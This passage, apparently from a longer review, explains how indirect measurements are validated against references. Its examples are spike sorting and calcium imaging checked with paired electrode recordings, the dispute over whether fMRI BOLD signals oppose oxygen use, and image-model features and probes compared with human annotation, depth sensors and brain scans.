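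One indirect method uses a probe, a thin needle with up to several hundred recording sites. Each site picks up the activity of hundreds of nearby neurons. Software finds the voltage changes that look like spikes and groups them by their shape and their size at each site, because a neuron's spikes usually produce a similar pattern. Researchers call this spike sorting and call each group a unit. The claim that a unit is one neuron is a hypothesis, much like a feature's label. The unit may mix spikes from two neurons or contain only some of the spikes from one.

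Calcium imaging detects spikes indirectly, using light. When a neuron spikes, calcium flows in and makes an indicator inside the cell glow more brightly. A microscope can film hundreds of cells at once, but the glow fades much more slowly than the spike, so software has to estimate the spikes from a blurred and noisy trace.

### Recording one neuron in two ways

To test spike sorting, researchers insert a probe into the brain and lower a glass pipette towards it until the tip touches a neuron. They can't see either device inside the tissue, but the two must come within about 100 micrometres of each other. Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016), in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, used two motorized arms whose positions agreed to within about 10 micrometres after calibration. They recorded 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe in 11 anaesthetized rats.

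In one example, the spikes at the pipette measured about 4 millivolts, which leaves little doubt about when the neuron fired. The pipette's reading also doesn't depend on how the software groups the probe's signals, so the errors of the two methods should be mostly independent. The pipette is still not a perfect reference, because in two of the recordings it had probably not made full contact with the cell.

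With calcium imaging, researchers can use the microscope to steer a pipette to a glowing cell. In *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) made paired recordings of 213 neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized mice. They kept 48 after excluding recordings with movement, unstable signals and other faults. In *Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data*, Rupprecht, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 spikes from 21 excitatory and 23 inhibitory neurons in spinal cords removed from mice.

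### How well spike sorting works

*SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of spike sorters. It tested ten sorters on 650 recordings with about 35,000 reference units. Nearly all of these units are simulated, because the collection draws on only 174 paired recordings and each supplies one reference neuron.

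For each reference neuron, SpikeForest finds the unit whose spike times agree best and calculates

accuracy = correct spikes / (correct + missed + false spikes)

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, and the best unit contains 900 of those spikes and 100 others. Its precision and recall are both 90%, but its accuracy is 900/1,100, or 82%.

No sorter was the most accurate on every kind of recording. On the paired recordings, precision was generally much lower than recall, so false spikes outnumbered missed ones. In the simulations, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues suggest that the simulations may not reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue. If so, a laboratory that chose a sorter using only the simulated results could underestimate how many false spikes to expect.

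Paired recordings miss other failures. A sorter can report many units that match no neuron without lowering its score, because only the best match counts. The small number of neurons also makes the rankings unstable. One group of recordings had 15 reference neurons, and only 11 of them gave a strong enough signal for any sorter to find. A single wrong split or merge could change a sorter's average accuracy for that group by as much as 0.05, enough to decide which sorter ranked first.

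Most laboratories have no reference for their own recordings, so they judge units by measures such as signal strength and how often a unit appears to fire twice within 2.5 milliseconds, which a single neuron rarely does. Magland and colleagues compared these measures with true accuracy on one set of simulated recordings. Double firing helped predict accuracy for the sorter IronClust but not for KiloSort. A measure that is useful for checking one sorter's output may therefore be of little use for another's.

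### How many spikes calcium imaging detects

Huang and colleagues filmed each neuron close up, capturing an area about 20 micrometres wide. Most experiments film an area hundreds of micrometres wide, so the microscope collects less light from each cell. To estimate performance under those conditions, the researchers degraded their recordings to mimic filming an area 412 micrometres wide. The noise then resembled that of 11,816 neurons from a public collection of ordinary recordings.

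These are the shares of isolated single spikes that software detected when it raised a false alarm in 1% of the periods without spikes. GCaMP6s and GCaMP6f are two common indicators:

| Recording and analysis | GCaMP6s | GCaMP6f |
|---|---|---|
| Close up, tuned with the true spike times | 70–80% | 40–60% |
| Wide view, tuned with the true spike times | 32–43% | 16–21% |
| Wide view, without the true spike times | Often below 10% | Often below 10% |

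The last row is closest to ordinary use, because experimenters don't normally have an electrode on each cell. The same algorithms often detected about 80% of five-spike bursts, but single spikes were the most common events.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high when detection is this poor. Suppose 500 of 10,000 short periods contain a single spike and the rest contain none. An algorithm that detects 10% of the spikes finds 50 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so about two thirds of its detections are wrong. It also misses the other 450 spikes, so a quiet trace is weak evidence that a neuron was silent.

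### Using a calibration on other cells and indicators

CASCADE is a neural network that estimates spike rates from fluorescence. It was trained on paired recordings, mostly of excitatory neurons in the cortex. Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether it also works in the spinal cord, where the fluorescence took several times longer to fade than in their comparison recordings from the cortex.

The cortical version's estimates had a median correlation of about 0.47 with the true spike rates, compared with 0.25 for the raw fluorescence. The researchers then retrained the network on spinal neurons, always leaving out the neuron they were testing. This raised the median by 8% for inhibitory neurons but did not reliably improve it for excitatory ones. Versions trained on one spinal cell type and tested on the other did worse than the cortical version. A larger and more varied reference set was apparently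 more useful than a small one from the same tissue.

Correlation does not detect errors of scale, since halving every estimate leaves it unchanged. In rapid bursts with a median of 13.6 spikes, the cortical version estimated 7.9 and the retrained version 9.4. Rupprecht and colleagues also tested whether the retrained versions could identify which of two five-second periods contained more spikes, where guessing gives 50%. They were right 63% of the time for inhibitory cells and 68% for excitatory ones when the periods came from different neurons, and 83% and 78% when both came from the same neuron. Calcium imaging is therefore much more reliable for showing that a neuron has become more active than for showing that it is more active than its neighbour.

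Yue, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeSSL*, ran a broader test with 33 sets of paired recordings and 11 indicators. They trained a new network, SpikeSSL, with and without each of five groups of recordings, and measured its correlation with the true spike rates:

| Test recordings | Group included in training | Group left out | Left out, with simulated data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex, OGB-1 dye | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
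| Visual cortex, GCaMP6s | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Visual cortex, GCaMP8 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Red indicators | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Spinal cord, GCaMP6s | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The largest drop was in the spinal cord, even though recordings made with the same indicator in the visual cortex remained in the training data. Training on an indicator in one tissue evidently does not guarantee that a calibration will work in another. Adding about 11,000 simulated recordings recovered more than half of the average loss.

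The absolute scores depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of 0.15 for CASCADE in the spinal cord, even with spinal recordings in its training data. Rupprecht and colleagues report about 0.47 with no spinal recordings in the training data. They adjusted all recordings to one frame rate and noise level and corrected for delays, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between them.

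Calcium indicators differ in how they respond to bursts of spikes. Broussard, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*, found that ten rapid spikes produced a signal about 20 times as large as a single spike did with GCaMP6f, but only about three times as large with the newer jGCaMP8f. The jGCaMP8f signal also faded about three times more slowly after such a burst than after one spike. Software that uses a constant fading rate will count this slower fading as additional spikes.

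Broussard and colleagues measured these effects in purified indicator protein and in brain slices, then built a model of the indicator and used it to generate artificial training data. Networks trained on these data estimated spikes more accurately than CASCADE and a similar network trained on real paired recordings. Knowing in detail how an instrument distorts a signal can thus reduce the need for reference data in training, though they still needed real paired recordings to show that the method worked.

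### Errors in awake animals

Most tests of spike sorting have used simulations, anaesthetized animals or isolated tissue. In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* (November 2026), Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues reported paired recordings from awake mice and concluded that conventional benchmarks probably overstate how well sorting works in the awake brain.

Missed spikes were concentrated where a neuron fired a burst while its spikes overlapped with those of other neurons. Both conditions make a spike hard to recognize, because spikes within a burst can vary in shape and overlapping spikes add up to a pattern that matches neither neuron. The software had apparently detected most of the missed spikes but assigned them to other units. Those units contained so many unrelated spikes that merging them with the correct unit would have introduced new errors.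 Roughly half of the false spikes probably came from overlaps that the software had separated wrongly.

Errors of this kind can make two unrelated neurons appear related. Suppose two neurons fire independently, each at 10 spikes per second for 1,000 seconds. By chance, about 200 pairs of their spikes will fall within a millisecond of each other. If the sorter misses the first neuron's spike in half of these pairs, it loses only 100 of that neuron's 10,000 spikes, so its accuracy is 99%. But only about 100 of the pairs remain, so the neurons seem to fire together less often than expected by chance, as if one were inhibiting the other. If the sorter had missed 100 spikes at random, about 198 pairs would remain.

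The opposite error creates false synchrony. If the sorter counts 1% of one neuron's spikes a second time as spikes of the other, it adds 100 near-simultaneous pairs, and the accuracy for the other neuron is still 99%. The errors can also depend on behaviour. If a neuron bursts more when the mouse runs, the sorter may miss a larger share of its spikes then and hide a real increase in activity.

Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022), in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, used simulated recordings to test how well spike sorters handle pairs of neurons that fire at nearly the same time. Most of the sorters had an average accuracy of about 0.95, but all of them missed some near-simultaneous spikes from neurons with similar signals. Some sorters' estimates of how often two neurons fired nearly simultaneously were wrong by more than 50%. Garcia and colleagues used simulations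 because checking the relation between two neurons' firing requires knowing the true spikes of both, and a pipette normally records only one.

*A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* proposes a way to find unreliable units without a reference. The researcher changes a neuron's assumed firing rate and sorts the recording again. If the neuron's signal is clear, the number of spikes found should hardly change. This can expose ambiguous spikes, but not those that the software assigns to the wrong neuron with high confidence.

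### From a few reachable neurons to the rest

When a reference set is used to predict how well a method will work on another neuron, the relevant sample size is the number of cells, not the number of spikes. Rupprecht and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 spikes, but their sample for this purpose is 44 cells. Even if a sorter succeeded on every cell in a set of 11, a failure rate of up to 24% among similar neurons would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

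The neurons in these sets are also not a random sample. Neto and colleagues found neurons by watching for spikes as the pipette advanced, and Rupprecht and colleagues chose cells that were active spontaneously or when stimulated, so both methods tend to leave out silent neurons. Later users may narrow the selection further. *Benchmarking spike source localization algorithms in high density probes* (2025) used only the 11 of 43 paired recordings with the strongest signals and the most certain pairing. Choosing clear cases makes the reference more reliable but removes the cells on which the indirect method is most likely to fail. There may be many such cells, since sorters isolated only about 10% of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe in simulated recordings described in *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*.

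A change in conditions can lower accuracy even if the software handles each kind of spike as before. Suppose a sorter finds 98% of ordinary spikes but only 60% of those in overlapping bursts. If overlapping bursts contain 2% of the spikes in anaesthetized animals, its overall recall is 97%. If they contain 20% in awake animals, its recall falls to 90%. Researchers who know both detection rates can predict this drop from the new proportions. If the reference set contains almost no overlapping bursts, they can't estimate the 60% rate, and more recordings under the same conditions would mainly make the 98% estimate more precise.

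## Brain-scan signals checked against oxygen use

An electrode touching a neuron records its spikes far more reliably than software can estimate them, so when the two disagree, the estimate is usually wrong. Functional MRI (fMRI), the standard method for imaging activity across the human brain, has no equally reliable reference in routine use. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) compared the fMRI signal with an estimate of oxygen use and found that the two often changed in opposite directions. A reanalysis of the same data six months later attributed most of this disagreement to noise in the oxygen estimate.

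### Why the signal usually rises with activity

Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood. Once it has released its oxygen, it disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal. fMRI therefore measures changes in deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the result is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Researchers record it separately for thousands of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that were about 3 millimetres wide in this study.

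Active neurons use more oxygen, which on its own would lower the BOLD signal. But blood flow also increases, typically by two to four times as large a percentage. The extra blood delivers more oxygen than the tissue uses, so the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. Slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2016) illustrate this with a 1986 experiment by Fox and Raichle, in which the share of oxygen that the tissue took from the blood fell by 19% during stimulation. Researchers therefore usually interpret a rise in BOLD as more neural activity and a fall as less.

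Oxygen use can be calculated from Fick's principle:

oxygen use = blood flow × share of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

In an example from Epp and colleagues, oxygen use rises by 23% but blood flow rises by only about 5%. The share extracted must then rise by a factor of 1.23/1.05, or about 17%. The blood leaving the tissue contains more deoxygenated haemoglobin than before, so BOLD falls although the tissue is using more oxygen. The Davis model, a standard description of this relationship, predicts the size of the fall:

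BOLD change = M × [1 − f^(α−β) × r^β]

Here f is blood flow and r is oxygen use, both relative to their starting values. M is the largest possible BOLD increase, α relates blood volume to blood flow, and β depends on the anatomy of the small vessels. With typical values (M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3), the formula gives a BOLD change of −1.3% for the example. If blood flow had risen by 46%, twice the increase in oxygen use, the change would be +0.7%. The same increase in oxygen use can therefore raise or lower BOLD, depending on how much blood flow changes.

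### Opposite signs in about 40% of voxels

Epp and colleagues tested how often this happens in 40 healthy adults. In one session, the participants completed number sequences and did an easy control task, deciding whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. Thirty also recalled personal memories and rested. The researchers alternated ordinary BOLD scans with scans that measured blood flow and oxygen extraction.

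They then took the voxels with a significant BOLD change and counted those in which estimated oxygen use had changed in the opposite direction:

| Comparison | Opposite sign, BOLD increases | Opposite sign, BOLD decreases |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and letter task | 31% | 66% |
| Calculation and rest | 36% | 52% |
| Memory and letter task | 12% | 54% |
| Calculation and letter task, ten new participants | 40% | 40% |

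The BOLD signal and oxygen use changed in opposite directions in about 40% of voxels with significant BOLD changes. Epp and colleagues propose that these voxels have a surplus of oxygen and meet extra demand mainly by extracting more oxygen from the blood, with little increase in blood flow.

The averages are less striking than the counts. Where BOLD rose during calculation, by 0.37% on average, blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, as the usual interpretation predicts. Where BOLD fell, by 0.26% on average, neither blood flow nor oxygen use changed much. If oxygen use in those areas did not change, random error would put about half of the voxel estimates above zero, and each of those would count as an opposite response. Counting signs also treats an estimated change of +0.1% the same as one of +10%.

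### An oxygen estimate that includes BOLD

The voxel counts also depended on a reference that Epp and colleagues had calculated partly from BOLD. To measure oxygen extraction, they used R2′, a rate of signal decay that rises with deoxygenated haemoglobin, and divided it by blood volume. Head movement makes R2′ hard to measure during a task. To reduce this noise, they measured R2′ in the control condition and used the BOLD change to estimate its value during the task:

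proportional change in R2′ = −(BOLD change) / (TE × R2′₀)

TE is a scanner setting of 0.03 seconds, and R2′₀ is the control value, which averaged about 5.3 per second. With these values, the formula multiplies the BOLD change by about −6.3. A BOLD decrease of 0.26% therefore becomes a 1.6% increase in estimated extraction, and the same increase in estimated oxygen use if blood flow and volume stay the same. A voxel counts as showing agreement only if its measured blood flow changes in the same direction as BOLD and by more than about 6.3 times as much. If the scan misses a real fall in blood flow, BOLD and oxygen use will appear to change in opposite directions in that voxel.

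The calculation has a sound physical basis, because if blood flow and volume are constant, a fall in BOLD means that the tissue is extracting more oxygen. But the two channels share errors, since random noise that raises the BOLD reading also lowers the oxygen estimate. This makes the channels disagree too often, although shared errors usually have the opposite effect.

The supplement to *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* reports the average change in oxygen use in areas where BOLD fell during calculation compared with the letter task. The change was zero when the researchers measured R2′ directly and +1.7% when they estimated it from BOLD. They say the BOLD-based analysis strengthened their results, but the difference between the two figures is close to the 1.6% that the formula would add even if oxygen use had not changed.

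Epp and colleagues also recalculated oxygen use with the Davis model and found that it changed in the opposite direction to BOLD in 41% of voxels with BOLD increases and 65% of those with decreases. This check is not independent, because the Davis calculation also uses BOLD, with its sign reversed.

The areas where the study found reduced blood flow resembled those in a 1997 study using positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks radioactive substances in the body. The resting extraction values also resembled other PET results. These comparisons support the separate measurements of blood flow and extraction, but they do not test whether oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to BOLD in individual voxels.

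Two external sets of brain scans showed that the voxels with opposite signs contained more veins and slightly less deoxygenated haemoglobin, so they probably do differ from the others. However, the difference could affect the measurement as well as the physiology, since previous research has traced some apparent decreases in oxygen use to large veins.

### Counting the variation between participants

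In *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026) reanalysed the calculation and letter tasks for the 38 participants with complete data. Using group averages, they also found opposite signs in about 35% of voxels. They then tested whether each average differed reliably from zero.

In one example voxel, BOLD rises by 0.5% and oxygen use falls by 5% on average, but estimates of the change in oxygen use for individual participants range from −50% to +40%. The original method would count this voxel as having opposite signs, however uncertain the average is.

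In voxels with significant BOLD changes, the standard deviation between participants was typically 3.7 times the average change for oxygen use, compared with 1.6 times for BOLD. With 38 participants, a typical average change in oxygen use is therefore only about 1.7 standard errors from zero (√38/3.7). This falls short of the usual 5% threshold even before correcting for testing thousands of voxels.

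After correcting for multiple tests, Goltermann and colleagues classified the voxels as follows:

| BOLD response | Oxygen use changed in the same direction | Oxygen use changed in the opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Increase | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Decrease | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Among the voxels they could classify, about 98% of BOLD increases matched the direction of oxygen use, but about 90% of BOLD decreases did not. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the evidence that BOLD increases can mislead about oxygen use, but leaves some evidence that BOLD decreases can. Goltermann and colleagues note that earlier studies combining PET with fMRI also found mismatches for BOLD decreases. Epp and colleagues had found a similar difference between increases and decreases in a control analysis limited to voxels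 with significant changes in oxygen use.

People who repeat the finding can miss this distinction. In a 2026 article about blood flow in mice, the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported that studies had already shown higher BOLD signals alongside decreased oxygen metabolism. The reanalysis found almost no reliable cases of that combination.

Nearly all the significant changes in oxygen use were increases, whether BOLD rose or fell, so the pattern in the table could also come from something that raised the oxygen estimates across the whole brain during calculation. Such a rise would make most BOLD increases appear to match and most decreases appear not to. It could reflect a real rise in oxygen use or a bias in the method, and the classification cannot distinguish between them.

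A stricter test compared the direction of the BOLD and oxygen-use changes within each participant. A voxel counted as reliably matching if both changed in the same direction in at least 81% of participants. Only 65 of 19,190 voxels met this standard, and 10 met the equivalent standard for opposite directions. The average matching rate was 54%, little better than chance.

### How much noise can explain

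Noise in a reference weakens its correlation with a good signal and can reverse the sign of a small change. If the true change in oxygen use equals one standard error of the estimate, the estimate will have the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If the true change is a quarter of a standard error, this rises to about 40%.

Huth had already shown the problem in a simulation, using effect sizes from the original study and moderate levels of noise. BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction in the simulated brain, but their estimated changes had opposite signs in about 40% of voxels. Huth chose the noise levels, so the simulation shows only that noise could have produced the published figure.

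Noise of this kind should produce opposite signs in no more than about half of the voxels if the true changes always match and the errors are independent and centred on zero. In the main comparison, 66% of voxels with BOLD decreases had opposite signs, so there must be a real mismatch, errors shared by many voxels, or a bias such as the one introduced by calculating oxygen use from BOLD. The drop to 40% in the ten new participants makes it harder to attribute all of the 66% to stable physiology, although a sample of ten is noisy.

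### What an unclassified voxel means

eLife published the reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, in June 2026 and assessed its case as convincing. In the public reviews, however, one reviewer objected that the 77.2% of voxels without a significant change could include some in which oxygen use really stayed the same. BOLD increases without any change in oxygen use would be an important finding and would not support the usual interpretation of BOLD.

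To illustrate the objection, suppose the individual estimates in the example voxel have a standard deviation of 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the average change in oxygen use then runs from about −11.6% to +1.6%. These data are compatible with a substantial fall, no change or a small rise, so they neither confirm nor refute the usual interpretation for that voxel. To show that oxygen use did not change, researchers would need an interval entirely within a narrow range around zero that they had chosen in advance.

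A second reviewer questioned whether the reanalysis had itself increased the uncertainty. Goltermann and colleagues calculated the change in oxygen use differently from the original researchers, who had chosen their method to reduce the spread of errors. The reanalysis also used a different statistical procedure to select voxels, which may have lowered the number with opposite signs. The reviewer suggested that the original scans might underestimate blood flow and overestimate the relevant blood volume in some voxels. These errors would lower the estimates of oxygen use, and a test based on variation between participants would not detect them because they would affect every participant.

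The published version of the reanalysis includes no reply from Epp and colleagues. Their original control analyses address some of the possible biases, but not the reviewer's point about voxels with no significant change.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to measure oxygen use with PET while the same people perform the same tasks. PET with radioactive oxygen is the accepted standard for this measurement, and it does not use the BOLD signal. But it is difficult because it requires three short-lived tracers, a cyclotron on site to make them, and blood samples from an artery. Researchers could limit the work by using the existing data to pick a few regions where the two sides predict different results, then scanning new participants.

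Repeating the MRI measurements would be easier. Researchers could identify voxels with opposite signs in one session and check them in a second, using separate control scans each time. If the opposite signs came from random noise, most of them should disappear. Researchers could also remove the shared noise by selecting voxels using one BOLD scan and calculating oxygen use from another, or by measuring R2′ directly during the task. Repetition would not remove a bias present in every scan, such as one caused by large veins.

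A larger sample would also help. For a voxel with the typical variation in the reanalysis, about 110 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in oxygen use, before correcting for multiple tests. The number needed is probably higher, because noise tends to make small average changes look larger than they are.

Oxygen use is itself an indirect sign of neural activity, so even measuring it precisely would not fully establish what BOLD reveals about neurons. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) reports that the relationship between blood flow and neural activity varies between brain regions and mental states, and that a new mouse study attributes blood flow to the interplay of two groups of brain cells. Changes in BOLD and oxygen use could therefore match in a voxel while both give an incomplete picture of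 what its neurons are doing.

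## Image features checked against annotation, depth and brain recordings

Researchers can also compare an image model with brain scans of people viewing the same photographs. Two other references are the outlines people draw around objects in photographs and the distances measured by a depth sensor. The three references differ in how much they depend on the picture the model receives.

### Overlap with hand-drawn regions

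Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an influential way to compare single units of an image network with human annotation. They combined collections of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the photographs. They then enlarged the unit's activity map to the size of the picture and highlighted the areas above that level. The score for a concept is

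overlap = pixels both highlighted and marked / pixels highlighted, marked or both

Suppose the unit highlights about 50,000 of the 10 million pixels in the photographs. People have marked 60,000 pixels as lamps, and the unit highlights 20,000 of those. The score is the 20,000 shared pixels divided by the 90,000 pixels that are in at least one of the two sets, or about 0.22.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with its highest-scoring concept. In the lamp example, about 4,200 shared pixels would be enough to pass, although more than 90% of the highlighted area would lie outside the lamps. But a much stricter threshold would rule out detectors for large objects. If sky covered 1 million pixels, a unit that highlighted only sky could score at most 0.05.

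When the researchers randomly mixed the 256 units in one network's top layer, the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, even though the mixing preserved all the information in the layer. The matches are therefore not an automatic result of comparing many units with many concepts. Human raters also judged the labels for units that people had already found interpretable. In the top layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the bottom layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method did worse there because the annotations included few of the simple patterns that those units respond to. It can only choose from concepts that people have marked, and it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

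### Mistakes that annotators and models share

Annotators and models can make the same mistakes. For example, both may take a yellow blur for a ball because it is above a tennis court. If the blur is really a leaf, the annotation will still match the feature, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Accurate annotation can also support the wrong label if an object usually appears against the same background. Suppose 100 photographs contain a ball, and 90 of these show tennis. Another ten tennis photographs have no visible ball. A feature that is active on all the tennis photographs and no others has 90% precision and 90% recall for "sports ball", although its activity doesn't depend on the ball. Outlines of the balls help to distinguish a ball feature from a tennis feature, but less so when the ball is smaller than one cell of the feature's activity map.

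Outlines can also mislead when a feature is active away from the object it depends on. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a widely used model trained on unlabeled images. For many kinds of object, one of the features that contributed most to recognizing the object was active almost everywhere except on it. When the researchers masked a rabbit, the corresponding feature was no longer active in the background. An overlap score would match this feature with grass or sky and would not show that it depends on the rabbit.

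### Pictures that differ in one attribute

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, addressed the background problem by editing pictures with an image generator to make two sets of pairs. In synCUB (2,933 pairs), one attribute of a bird changes, such as its breast pattern, while its pose and background stay the same. In synCOCO (2,534 pairs), one kind of object disappears from an everyday scene.

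The researchers first matched SAE features to annotations on ordinary photographs, allowing up to three features per concept. They then checked whether the matched features switched on when the concept appeared and off when it disappeared:

score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

For example, a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted in 100 image pairs. The "spotted" features switch on in 50 pairs and off in 10, an average change of +0.4. The "solid" features switch off in 35 and on in 5, an average change of −0.3. The score is the difference between these averages, 0.7 out of a possible 2. In synCOCO, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

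One SAE feature that matched "sports ball" shows why this test is needed. The four photographs that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball and was not labeled "sports ball". Another group of features matched "orange upperparts" but also responded strongly to birds with orange underparts, so "orange" would have described them better.

SAEs that matched the annotations better did not reliably score better on the editing test. When TopK SAEs were trained on bird images using activations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 features, but editing scores peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Across all the SAEs tested on everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when several features could represent a concept,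 and negatively correlated when only one could. Untrained SAEs scored near zero on the editing test, so the test does detect something that training adds.

The edited pairs also contain errors. Reviewers inspected every synCOCO pair that had passed an automatic check and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object remained. They reviewed only some of the bird pairs, and a blind sample suggested that about 10% of the unreviewed ones were faulty.

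When an edit left an attribute unchanged, the features matched to that attribute still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the one for birds is a sizeable background rate. Some of the switching may be a response to traces left by the editing. Comparing each edit with an unrelated one of similar size in the same picture would help to show how much.

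### Distances measured by a sensor

A depth sensor provides information that the model never receives. The Kinect camera used for NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, measures distance with infrared light. It can fail on glass or shiny surfaces, but its errors have little to do with how a model processes a colour photograph.

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained probes to predict the distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel from the activations of existing models. These are the results for five models of similar size on NYUv2:

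| Model | Training task | Typical depth error (root mean square) | Pixels with depth within a factor of 1.25 | Pixels with orientation within 11.25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Learning from unlabelled images | 0.33 m | 93% | 62% |
| DeiT III | Classifying images | 0.42 m | 87% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from captions | 0.48 m | 83% | 58% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.66 m | 68% | 45% |
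| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 0.95 m | 52% | 29% |

DINOv2 had a lower error than MiDaS, a larger model trained to estimate depth, which had an error of 0.53 metres. DINOv2 was not trained on depth measurements, but its developers had used NYUv2 to help select its training images, which may have given it an advantage on similar scenes.

The probe combined activations from several layers and neighbouring positions, so it could have computed some of the depth itself. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a larger version of DINOv2 had an error of 0.37 metres with a linear probe, so most of the information was easy to read. Its error on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, was 2.62 metres, and the DINOv3 model reduced this by 0.28 metres.

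CLIP's poor result is harder to interpret. A version of CLIP with a different architecture, trained on the same captioned images and task, had an error of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.94 for the version that did poorly. A failed probe may therefore reflect how a model arranges information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which tested 14 image models, similarly concludes that the information is not shown to be absent when a probe does no better than one trained on shuffled answers.

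### How much of the agreement is about depth

A depth probe can succeed partly because ordinary rooms have a predictable layout. The floor at the bottom of a photograph is usually close to the camera, so the probe can predict distance fairly well from position alone. El Banani and colleagues suggest that CLIP and MAE features added little to this. Position is less useful on NAVI, a collection of single objects in many poses. There, depth predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 25% of pixels with CLIP and 69% with DINOv2, although the task also differs because it uses relative depth.

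In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a network with random weights to measure how well depth can be predicted without learned features. The best average error on NYUv2 was about 1.07 metres, which is better than always guessing the average depth. When the same network was trained to classify images, the error fell 18% to 0.875 metres. That reduction is better evidence of learned depth information than the 0.875-metre error alone.

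Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction from the activations. At layer 8, the probe's error rose from 0.875 to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions hardly changed it. A linear probe predicts w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the probe's direction and b is a constant. Removing w from h makes w·h zero, so the probe predicts b for every part of every image, whether or not other directions still carry depth information. The rise in error therefore does not show that the depth information lies in one direction. Training a new probe after the removal would test this. Showing that the model uses depth would require measuring whether the removal changes its classifications.

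Other studies test whether probes work outside their training conditions. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (November 2026) used probes to estimate the camera's viewing direction. With spheres, the error for a large version of DINOv2 rose only from 2.6° within the range of the training cameras to 6.8° outside it, but with cylinders it rose from 1.2° to 54.6°. High accuracy on new images from familiar viewpoints therefore does not guarantee that a probe has found a general representation of direction. El Banani and colleagues also found that models were poor at matching a physical point across two very different views, so "depth from this viewpoint" is a safer label than "three-dimensional shape".

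Depth probes can also detect information about hidden surfaces. *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) used linear probes to predict the distances of successive surfaces along each line of sight, including those hidden behind others. Always predicting the average gave a relative error of 0.319, while probes on two models built for 3D tasks reached 0.197 and 0.167.

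Fel and colleagues calculated how much each SAE feature contributed to a linear depth estimate from DINOv2, then altered the images to remove particular visual cues. The most important features fell into three main groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. Because such features can indicate depth without representing distance itself, even an accurate probe does not justify labelling individual features "depth".

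In ordinary scenes, these cues and the sensor's readings usually agree. They would disagree on a life-size poster of a corridor, because its lines converge but the sensor measures a flat surface. A feature that stayed active on the poster would be better labelled "converging lines".

### Brain responses to the same photographs

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with fMRI recordings from eight people. Each person was due to view 10,000 photographs three times, but only four completed every session. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of six image models. For each voxel, they then found the feature whose response across the photographs had the highest correlation with the voxel's response.

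The highest correlation for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over voxels was only 0.24, even after choosing the best feature from all the models and layers. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a voxel's signal. Noise in the scans lowers this figure, and choosing the best feature raises it.

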